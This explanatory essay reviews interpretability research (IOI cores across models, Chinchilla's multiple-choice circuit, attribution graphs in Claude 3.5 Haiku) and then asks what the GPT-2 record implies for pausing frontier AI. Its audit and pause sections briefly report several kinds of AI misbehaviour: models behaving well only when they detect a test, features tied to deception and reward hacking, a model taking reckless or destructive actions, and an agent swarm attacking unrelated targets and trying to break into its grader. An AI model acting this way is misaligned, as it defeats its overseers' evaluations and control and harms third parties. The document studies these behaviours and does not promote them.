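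To find a core at one layer and token position, the method looks for directions that both vary between prompts and affect the output:

1. Record the activations on many prompts and subtract their average. This gives a matrix $\mathbf{H}$ with one row per prompt.
2. For each prompt, calculate the gradient of the task's score, which measures how the score would respond to a small change in each activation. These gradients form a second matrix, $\mathbf{J}$.
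3. Multiply the two and use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into patterns ordered by strength:

$$\mathbf{H}\mathbf{J}^{\top} = \mathbf{U}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^{\top}$$

4. Keep the $r$ strongest patterns, $\mathbf{U}_r$, and convert them back into directions in the activations. The core is the space spanned by $\mathbf{H}^{\top}\mathbf{U}_r$.

An invented layer has three activations. On four prompts they are (10, 0, 1), (10, 0, −1), (−10, 0, 1) and (−10, 0, −1), and the gradient is always (0, 10, 1). The first activation varies most but has no effect on the score, while the second would have the largest effect but never varies. The dot product of each prompt's activations with the gradient is 1, −1, 1 and −1, which equals the third activation, so the core is the direction (0, 0, 1). PCA would have given the direction of the first activation, and the gradient alone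 would have given a direction mostly along the second.

Three interventions then test the core. If $\mathbf{P}$ projects onto the core and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation, an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ becomes

$$\text{keep: } \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{P}(\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}) \qquad \text{remove: } \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{P}(\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}) \qquad \text{flip: } \mathbf{h} - 2\mathbf{P}(\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

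For IOI, Schiffman used pairs of prompts that differ only in which of two names appears twice, and recorded the area under the ROC curve. A score of 1 means the model's preference always follows the right name, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it is always reversed.

A core at the final token alone was not the whole mechanism. Keeping only that core preserved the answers and flipping it reversed them, but after its removal five of the six models still scored at least 0.95. Schiffman therefore added a second core at the repeated name. With both, the results were:

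| Model | Depth of the two cores | Dimensions (name + final token) | Score with both removed | Change predicted by the model's own operator | Change predicted by other models' operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 50%, 75% | 14 + 2 | 0.55 | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-2 medium | 50%, 83% | 12 + 37 | 0.52 | 61% | 50% |
| GPT-2 large | 47%, 75% | 24 + 38 | 0.52 | 74% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25%, 72% | 32 + 35 | 0.63 | 81% | 63% |
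| Gemma 2 9B | 31%, 79% | 64 + 79 | 0.71 | 83% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 38%, 88% | 60 + 48 | 0.60 | 79% | 51% |

The removal scores come from prompts using Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, which Schiffman had not used to find the cores. On the same prompts, keeping only the two cores left the score at 1.00 in every model, and flipping either core lowered it to 0.07 or less.

In GPT-2 small, the two cores are where we would expect them from the 2022 circuit, so two very different methods locate the same two stages. The core at the repeated name comes after six layers, when all but one of the duplicate-token and induction heads have acted. The core at the final token comes after nine layers, after the S-inhibition heads have acted but before the name movers do.

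The last two columns of the table concern the link between the stages. Schiffman fitted a matrix $\mathbf{A}$, the operator, that predicts the core at the final token from the core at the repeated name:

$$\Delta_{\text{final}} \approx \mathbf{A}\,\Delta_{\text{name}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is how far that core's contents are from their average. Schiffman then swapped the contents of the name core between the two prompts in a pair. The model's own operator predicted between 61% and 87% of the resulting change at the final token. An operator taken from another model, with its coordinates translated, predicted 60% on average, compared with about 0% when the translation was deliberately scrambled.

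Some of this agreement follows from the task, because any model that gets IOI right must somehow move information to the end of the sentence about which name is repeated. But the borrowed operators also removed about half of the error left by the best single fixed direction, so the models share more than a yes-or-no signal. The comparison doesn't identify which heads are responsible, and it gives no evidence that Llama or Qwen has negative name movers or backup heads.

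The name core comes earlier in the newer models, between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through, and these models are harder to disable. With both cores removed, GPT-2 models perform almost at chance, but Gemma 2 still scores 0.71, so some of the information evidently bypasses the cores. The size of a core also depends partly on how it is defined, because no clear gap separates its dimensions from the rest. Schiffman chose the smallest core that passed a set of cut-offs.

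Choosing between singular and plural verbs is simpler. In all six models, a single direction near the end of the network controls the choice. When Schiffman flipped it in the example "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. Flipping it throughout a longer text made GPT-2 medium write that "all men is created equal". This is good evidence of a shared representation of grammatical number, but a direction so late in the network shows the result of the computation and doesn't show how the model found the subject.

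### Circuit analysis of Chinchilla

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, while Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, has 5,120. In 2023 it was unclear whether the standard methods would be useful on a model that large. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used them to study how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge.

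To answer such a question, a model has to know the answer and also give the letter that stands for it. Smaller versions of Chinchilla fail at the letter:

| Parameters | Accuracy when naming the letter | Accuracy when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Random guessing would score 25%. On made-up questions that asked only which option matched a given word, again only the largest model did better than chance. Lieberum and his co-authors studied how this model finds the letter of the correct option, and left how it recalls knowledge to future work.

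They found 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, that accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the correct letter. When they copied the outputs of all 45 from one question into another, Chinchilla mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question. Their account of the main route has three steps:

1. "Content gatherer" heads attend from the final token to the text of the correct answer and bring information about it to the end of the prompt.
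2. "Correct letter" heads use that information in their queries, attend to the matching letter and copy it.
3. Later heads probably amplify the result.

The researchers located these components but had more trouble explaining them. They suspected that the correct letter heads find the "$n$th item in a list", and they reduced the heads' queries and keys to 3 dimensions without any loss on ordinary questions. If the explanation were complete, those 3 dimensions would work for any labels. They still worked when the researchers changed the punctuation between options, but they recovered only a third to a half of the performance when random capital letters replaced A, B, C and D. With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and these heads hardly seemed to contribute. The heads apparently combine a general sense of position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D.

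Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the methods scale, but called the results noisy and sometimes contradictory. For example, they could not satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct effects mattered much less when patched. Researchers studying GPT-2 small also found it easier to locate components than to say what they do on unfamiliar prompts.

### Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku

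Attribution graphs are built from features instead of attention heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) developed them on an 18-layer model at Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, in the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLP layers. For each prompt, they added back whatever the transcoder missed, kept the original model's attention patterns, and calculated how strongly the active features affected one another and the output. They then discarded the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

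One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model correctly answers "Austin". It could have memorised a link between the two cities, or it could have worked out the state first. The graph contained a path through the state:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the name of some capital city.
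3. The Texas features and the capital-city features together activate features that promote "Austin".

A graph describes the transcoder's version of the model, so the researchers tested each step on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

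The last result is the most convincing, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California. But the graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Claude uses the direct route as well as the two-step one.

This is no longer than the IOI circuit, but its intermediate result, Texas, appears nowhere in the prompt, so Claude has to supply it from what it learned in training. In the IOI circuit, a name mover head copies "Mary" from earlier in the sentence.

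A second case involves a computation that spans many tokens. Claude was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted a planned word in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with it 70% of the time. They found such features in only about half the poems they examined, which could mean that Claude doesn't always plan or that the transcoder missed the features.

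Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they say that even in those cases they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They wrote that a search for dangerous reasoning that used these methods and found none should only slightly change anyone's estimate of the danger.

The method's graphs take attention patterns as given, so they can't show why a head attends where it does. In Claude, one step in finding the opposite of "small" seemed to work by changing attention, and the graph missed it. In the central step of the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads also act by changing where the name movers attend, so a graph of this sort on an IOI prompt would leave out Wang and colleagues' most important finding.

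### Mechanisms that recur

Several types of mechanism in the old models closely resemble ones in larger models. Merullo and colleagues describe content gatherers in GPT-2 medium that do much the same job as Chinchilla's. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features in its late layers that become active just before a likely word and make that word less likely, including one for "Austin". These features resemble copy suppression in GPT-2 small, although Lindsey and colleagues are unsure of their purpose and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence.

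Arithmetic provides another parallel. To add 36 and 59, Claude estimates that the sum is near 92, separately looks up that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, and combines the two to get 95. Goodfire's transcoder work suggested that GPT-2 small handles the greater-than task similarly, combining a broad preference for later years with many narrow rules. But Claude applies its rule more widely than GPT-2 small does. Its "6 plus 9" feature is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where it helps to work out a journal's year from its volume number. GPT-2 small's circuit wrongly favors later years when a sentence gives the end of a war and asks for the start.

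Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had more features that respond to the same meaning in English, French and Chinese than a smaller model did. This suggests that larger models use components known from smaller models in more general ways.

### Interpretability in model audits

Developers publish system cards, which report a model's abilities and risks, when they release a model. Anthropic's cards have included tests of the model's internal activity since at least 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from that year, has a section on detecting and suppressing "evaluation awareness", the model's internal representation that it is being tested. This matters because a model could pass a test by behaving well only when it detects one.

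In 2026, Anthropic suppressed the same representation in Claude Opus 4.6. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse. Anthropic suggested that the ordinary tests may have made the model look safer than it is, or that the suppressed representation may be part of how the model recognises misuse in real use too.

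The audit of Claude Mythos Preview used a wider set of tools. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) called the model the company's most capable at the time. *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of an outside summary of the card, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass", and Anthropic used gradients to find which features influenced the model's behaviour. *Section 4b*, another page of the summary, reports that an automated system checked samples of the model's training transcripts for features linked to deception and reward hacking. The newsletter Astral Codex Ten reports that a linear probe detected evaluation awareness between 8% and 17% of the time.

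In June, Anthropic reported in its card for Mythos 5, copied in *Claude Fable 5* (2026), that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic also used interpretability to support the claim that the model's internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are transgressive.

Anthropic has also introduced a tool that describes activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that one network turns an activation vector into text, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. The two networks are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that these descriptions mentioned a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations.

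Only some of these tools owe much to small open models:

| Tool in the audits | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Cunningham and colleagues tested them on Pythia in 2023. Other early work used a purpose-built model with 512 neurons. |
| Gradients that identify influential features | Marks and colleagues did this on Pythia-70M, building on attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues had tested on GPT-2 small. |
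| Linear probes | Language researchers developed them mostly before GPT-2 existed. |
| Suppressing a representation | Researchers compared related steering methods on Gemma 2 in AxBench. |
| Natural language autoencoders | They share the SAE's goal of rebuilding activations from a readable description. |

The table shows which methods are similar and which came first, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic took a tool from a particular paper. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to research on sparse coding in the 1990s and date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019. The strongest evidence that Anthropic drew on work with old open models is the combination of SAE features with gradients, which Marks and colleagues had developed and tested on Pythia two years earlier.

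The audits mostly test whether a concept is present and what happens when someone suppresses it, which doesn't require a step-by-step account like the one for IOI. The doubts about SAE labels still apply. If a "security bypass" feature is inactive, the model may not be planning to bypass security, or another feature may have absorbed the case, as happened with words starting with S in Gemma 2. According to Astral Codex Ten's history of the field, SAE-like methods generally failed to beat simpler ones at practical jobs such as lie detection, which agrees with the benchmark results on Gemma.

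### Why the findings on old models are shallow

The old models may be unable to do anything deeper than copying, matching and comparing, the methods may be unable to detect deeper computations, or researchers may have chosen tasks that don't need them. Telling these explanations apart would require changing the model, the method and the task one at a time. Nobody has done this systematically, but some existing results come close.

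Schiffman studied IOI in Qwen2.5, which has about 260 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and found that it too performs the task through compact cores at the repeated name and the final token. Chinchilla's route to the correct letter is also short, although the model has 80 layers and answers two-thirds of the questions correctly. A very capable model can evidently use a simple mechanism for a simple task, so the shallowness of the best-known circuits is weak evidence that GPT-2 small can do nothing deeper. The researchers largely acknowledged this. Wang and colleagues deliberately picked an easy task, and Lieberum and colleagues picked the algorithmic part of theirs.

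The models did limit which tasks researchers could study, however. GPT-2 small can't do two-digit addition or weekday sums, so nobody could have found a mechanism for either in it. These failures seem to come more from what the model learned than from a lack of layers. GPT-2 small can perform 24 operations in a row, and the longest chain that researchers have traced on IOI uses six heads. Lieberum and colleagues likewise think that small versions of Chinchilla fail to pick the correct letter in multiple-choice questions because such questions are rare in the training text, and doubt that the task is inherently hard.

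The effect of better methods is clearest where the model and the task both stayed the same. Four years of new techniques on IOI in GPT-2 small have added detail but revealed no deeper reasoning. Goodfire's study of greater-than is the closest to a direct comparison with Claude because it used the same kind of transcoder. On the old model and the simple task, that method produced a collection of narrow rules. The method alone therefore can't explain the two-step recall and planned rhymes found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Finding them also required a model capable of both and researchers who gave it tasks that called for them.

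Current evidence suggests that the famous circuits are shallow mostly because researchers studied simple tasks, which they chose largely because the old models could do little else. With more capable models, the methods limit the findings more than the models' abilities do. Claude 3.5 Haiku can do far more than anyone has explained, and researchers found no satisfying explanation in its attribution graphs for about three-quarters of the prompts they tried. The methods also fall short on the old models, though on a smaller scale. The IOI circuit still reproduces few of GPT-2 small's errors unless researchers make dozens of additions to it, which they only partly understand.

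Gemma Scope 2 makes a more direct test possible because it includes transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family. Researchers could test every model size on the same two-step questions, such as the one about Dallas, and draw graphs for each. If the small models answer correctly only through shortcuts and the intermediate step appears at larger sizes, the old models were the main obstacle. If the larger models answer more questions correctly but researchers can explain a shrinking share of those answers with the graphs, the main obstacle is the method.

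## What the record implies for a pause in frontier AI development

Supporters of a pause in AI development often argue that alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, needs time to catch up with existing models. GPT-2 is an imperfect test of this argument. Researchers have had the same weights to study since 2019, but the rest of AI kept advancing during that time. A pause would stop the development of many models at once.

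### The argument for catching up

Early in 2023, Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and many others signed an open letter that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The blog Planned Obsolescence discussed the letter that April in *Is It Time for a Pause?*, which argued that holding off on training ever more powerful language models would leave more time for alignment research on existing ones. In the writer's view, after decades of speculation about alignment, models were finally capable enough for useful experiments on how they work, how to change their behaviour and how to notice deception. The writer expected a lot of progress within five years.

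Another supporter guessed that GPT-4 alone could supply hundreds of PhD theses on alignment and interpretability, or about five years of experiments without any more capable model. There may be that many open questions, but OpenAI never released GPT-4's weights, so doctoral students outside OpenAI could not have ablated one of its heads or trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its activations. A pause on its own gives more time mainly to people who already have access to the models.

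The *Planned Obsolescence* writer doubted that a six-month pause would achieve much and preferred requiring outside audits before developers train dangerous models. OpenAI was perhaps the only company able to train something larger than GPT-4 within six months. A pause would therefore have let its rivals catch up, and OpenAI might then have responded with an even bigger training run. The writer thought the most important time to pause would be when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans obsolete, and that this pause should last as long as alignment required. Until then, developers would ideally make models slightly bigger, stop to test them, and repeat. Both plans depend on how much researchers can learn from a model that has stopped changing.

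### Would research on weaker models be worse?

One critic replied later in 2023 that a pause would damage alignment research, because researchers improve their methods by testing them on models and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which the critic considered fairly well aligned already, so there would be little left to correct. The critic pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose system to experiment on and worked mostly on theory. The critic thought little of that work proved useful.

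Supporters of a pause objected that very few people had worked on alignment in those years, and that by 2023 there were plenty of experiments to run on existing models. The critic still thought the research would get considerably worse, but did not literally expect a return to pure theory.

The old models support the critic's point that a model's abilities limit what researchers can find in it. Studying GPT-2 small for longer would not have shown how a model does arithmetic with days of the week, because GPT-2 small can't do it. The same limit would apply to whichever models researchers had to work with during a pause.

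That limit is much higher now than in 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He is concerned partly because of the summer's attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. Researchers now have access to models that misbehave in ways worth studying. By Amodei's reasoning, GPT-2 is useful for studying how a network stores and moves information, but it is a poor subject for research on deception.

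The critic also called neural networks "white boxes", because anyone with the weights can read and change all of them, which nobody can do with a brain. Training relies on this access to correct unwanted behaviour, whether or not anyone understands the result. Another participant in the debate replied that seeing all the weights doesn't make a network a white box. In GPT-2 small, for example, researchers can read all 124 million parameters, but they can't say what eleven of the twelve MLP layers contribute to the choice between "Mary" and "John".

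Several of the critic's other objections don't depend on the quality of research. If a pause did not cover hardware, and chip performance for a given price kept doubling every two and a half years, the same money would buy 16 times the performance after a decade. Ending the pause could then cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Less cautious countries might also continue development during the pause. These risks could outweigh whatever researchers learned in that time, and studies of GPT-2 can't help estimate them.

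### The objection from GPT-2

The old models also suggest a more direct objection to the catch-up argument:

1. GPT-2's weights have not changed since 2019.
2. Researchers still understand GPT-2 only in part.
3. If the main obstacle to understanding models were that they keep changing, researchers would by now understand GPT-2 much better than they do.
4. Constant change is therefore not the main obstacle, and a pause would not be enough for research to catch up.

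The first premise is true, but it suggests a longer effort than there was. Wang and colleagues published their circuit for indirect object identification in 2022, and researchers began applying sparse autoencoders to language models the following year. Detailed work on GPT-2's mechanisms therefore covers about four years. Some of the people involved left early, including those at Redwood Research, which lost confidence in the approach within months of tracing the circuit.

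The evidence for the second premise is strong. Even on IOI, the most studied behaviour of GPT-2 small, the published circuit reproduces few of the model's errors. Cammarata's estimate that 70% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning does not cover what those neurons do together. But partial understanding can be enough for some purposes. Marks and colleagues removed a gender cue from a classifier without knowing how Pythia infers anyone's gender. The second premise is therefore a serious problem for a pause meant to explain a model completely, but less of one for a pause meant to improve ways of finding and fixing particular faults.

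The third premise is the weakest because it treats one obstacle as the only one. Suppose that fully explaining a model takes 2,000 researcher-years, and 50 people work on it for four years. They will finish 200 researcher-years of work, or 10% of the job. The shortage of people would be the problem, but someone who saw only the 10% might conclude that fixed weights didn't help. In the same four years, 1,000 researchers could do twice the work required, if they could divide it efficiently. These numbers are invented, but three real shortages could have had the same effect.

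In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that the field needed many more academic and independent researchers, and that it got less attention than the constant stream of new models. The lack of researchers and attention probably explains some of the slow progress, but it is hard to say how much without knowing how many people have worked on GPT-2 and for how long.

A shortage of computing power is a poor excuse in the case of GPT-2 small, which runs on a laptop. Amodei also notes that many parts of interpretability don't need huge computing resources. The shortage matters more for larger models, as the amount of computing used for Gemma Scope showed.

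GPT-2's weights stayed the same, but researchers kept having reasons to work on newer models instead. Cammarata helped to explain GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023 and published his new estimate three years later. Google DeepMind had to train a new set of SAEs when Gemma 3 replaced Gemma 2. A pause would remove much of this distraction, because the most capable models would stay the same too. This is the best reply to the third premise, because constant change may have slowed the work on GPT-2 after all by drawing people away from it.

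The last step of the argument also assumes that researchers would learn about as slowly from today's frontier models as they did from GPT-2. They might learn faster, because newer models have more abilities worth explaining and Cammarata may be right that larger models have narrower, more recognisable neurons. But larger models also contain far more to explain, and attribution graphs left most of it unexplained even in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is well behind the current frontier.

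Researchers have had free access to GPT-2, a fixed model that takes little compute to study, for several years and still understand only part of it. Keeping a model fixed is therefore not enough to understand it, but this does not show that doing so is useless. The evidence applies only to interpretability, and researchers could also spend a pause improving training methods, behavioural tests and security. GPT-2 provides very little evidence about how quickly that work would go, because it is too weak to show most of the behaviour that such work is meant to control.

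### GPT-2 is not a controlled experiment

To measure the effect of a pause, we would need to compare a world in which AI development stopped in 2019, when GPT-2 was released, with one in which it continued, and we have only the second. Researchers studied GPT-2 with ideas, tools and AI systems that came from outside the work on old models, and many of these would not have existed if development had stopped then.

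Some research on old models has relied on newer models and methods. GPT-4 generated explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons, Goodfire borrowed a type of transcoder from Anthropic, and Cammarata used AI tools for the 2026 estimate. A team with only GPT-2 and the methods of 2019 would have learned much less.

Other differences between GPT-2's history and a pause point in the opposite direction:

| Influence on the work on GPT-2 | What would change in a pause | Compared with a pause, GPT-2's history probably |
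|---|---|---|
| Newer models led to new methods | Fewer new methods from that source | overstates progress |
| AI assistants kept improving | Existing assistants stay, but improve more slowly | overstates progress |
| Anyone could download the weights | Most frontier models stay closed to outsiders | overstates progress |
| Newer models drew researchers away | Much less distraction | understates progress |
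| GPT-2 could do only simple tasks | Researchers have far more capable models to study | understates what they could find |

Nobody knows how large these effects are, so their net effect can't be calculated. The timing of the pause also matters. During a pause in 2019, researchers would have had no useful AI assistants, whereas a pause beginning now would leave them with systems that can write code and run experiments for hours.

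Help from AI assistants may not benefit interpretability as much as other alignment research. Barez and colleagues describe AI agents that investigate a model by choosing and running their own experiments. Some use interpretability tools, while others only write prompts and observe the answers. In one comparison, current tools for reading a model's activations gave the agents no clear advantage. AI assistants might therefore speed up behavioural testing during a pause without closing much of the gap in understanding.

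Some results on GPT-2 small did need little from outside. In 2026, researchers showed that the IOI circuit misses most of the model's errors, and they traced the causes mainly by patching, which was already the standard technique in 2022. Their study is the clearest case of researchers learning something important just by going back to a fixed model and testing it more thoroughly.

### How the field judges its own progress

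Researchers disagree about whether interpretability deserves the time a pause would provide. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) describe its returns as "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade of work and millions of dollars. They recommend spending less on it and planning on the assumption that it will fail.

Part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's case is historical. It begins with saliency maps, which long predate GPT-2 and highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In 2020, researchers found that these maps hardly changed when they replaced some of the classifier's layers with random values, so the maps could not have shown what the classifier had learned. In 2021, others found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one dataset and to another kind in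 a different dataset. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite months of work on Chinchilla that only partly explained how the model does one task, and Google DeepMind's disappointing results with SAEs.

They also argue that language models are complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't predict rain by following every molecule. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. Such a short explanation is bound to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

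The IOI circuit fits this argument well. Its 26 heads are a compact account that fails to reproduce most of the model's errors, and the larger circuit that reproduces more of them is much harder to keep in mind. Even small models have this problem, since GPT-2 small's weights are roughly 500,000 times the size of a one-kilobyte explanation.

But "roughly nonexistent" is too harsh. Researchers used their knowledge of a circuit to nearly double GPT-2 medium's accuracy on the Colored Objects task, and SHIFT repaired a biased classifier. Methods for editing facts stored in a model have also improved. According to Barez and colleagues, early versions considerably damaged the model's other abilities, but recent ones have largely reduced that damage.

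Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Simple directions of this kind did well at detecting concepts in the AxBench comparison on Gemma 2. But Barez and colleagues report that directions used for steering often work less well on tasks that differ from the examples used to find them. Researchers would also need models and time to improve representation engineering. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, their argument affects how researchers should use a pause more than whether to have one.

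In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field. He argues that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, because people built them and they are closed, deterministic systems. He also lists practical benefits. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Studying simple mechanisms was useful in this case, but it made AI systems more capable and not obviously safer.

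Potts writes that he still has no success story for interpretability in safety. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which at one point became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, worked out the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no circuit or feature played a part. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large amounts of adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to break down eventually.

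The closest thing to a success since Potts wrote in August 2025 may be Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The audit suppressed the model's sense of being tested, but it is unclear whether this exposed a hidden problem or created one.

Barez and colleagues take a position between these two. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow, and that a partial explanation can create false confidence. If a team examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no sign of deception, the other 70% may still contain some. They want researchers to state how much of a model they examined and limit their claims to that part.

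Explanations can take years to settle, even for very simple networks. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining things such as rotations. Another team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that included them both. These networks were far simpler than GPT-2, and nobody was waiting for a newer version. The example supports both readings of the work on old models, because researchers kept improving their explanation of a simple system but needed three attempts to reach the broader account.

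Barez and colleagues divide the field into several research programmes, two of which would need very different things from a pause. Researchers in pragmatic interpretability look for interventions that work now, without a full understanding of the model. Those in ambitious interpretability aim for verified guarantees, based either on complete and faithful circuits or on models designed to be easy to interpret. Pragmatic researchers could make good use of an extra year with current models, for example to test whether a probe for deception works in new situations. Four years of detailed work on GPT-2 small have not produced one complete circuit of the kind the ambitious programme needs.

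### How much time would be enough

In April 2025, Amodei described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He thought people could steer AI progress but not stop it. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way of diagnosing problems in very advanced models, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years, but he also thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If they did, interpretability would become reliable at least three years after they arrived.

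Amodei proposed restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. Even the whole lead would not close a three-year gap. But Amodei saw value in partial success, and Anthropic had the less demanding goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. He was also encouraged by recent progress, since a year earlier researchers could neither trace a model's reasoning nor identify millions of concepts inside it. Yet he estimated that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, which would be at most 3% of the total by that estimate.

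By September 2026, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, interpretability, the subject of the 2025 essay, was now one of several uses he listed for the time, along with better operations, alignment with human values and more testing.

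Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training, so under his plan developers would keep replacing frontier models and researchers would have no fixed target. Each model would stay at the frontier for longer, though, which would leave more time to train SAEs on it and repeat earlier experiments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

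*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) is a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if AI systems help with the research. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

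The work on GPT-2 gives some support to Lifland's doubts that one or two years would be enough. If four years of detailed work have not fully explained GPT-2 small, it would be reckless to plan on fully explaining a frontier model in half that time, even with more people and better tools. But neither Lifland's plan nor Amodei's requires a full explanation. They disagree about how much progress is enough, which research on GPT-2 can't determine.

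Supporters of a pause have suggested deciding in advance what would count as success. For interpretability, the old models are a good place to start, because researchers already know where their explanations of those models fail. The test could be whether researchers can use an explanation to predict which new prompts a model will get wrong, more accurately than someone who has studied only its behaviour. Researchers could try this on GPT-2 small now, and on a frontier model as soon as its developer gives them access.
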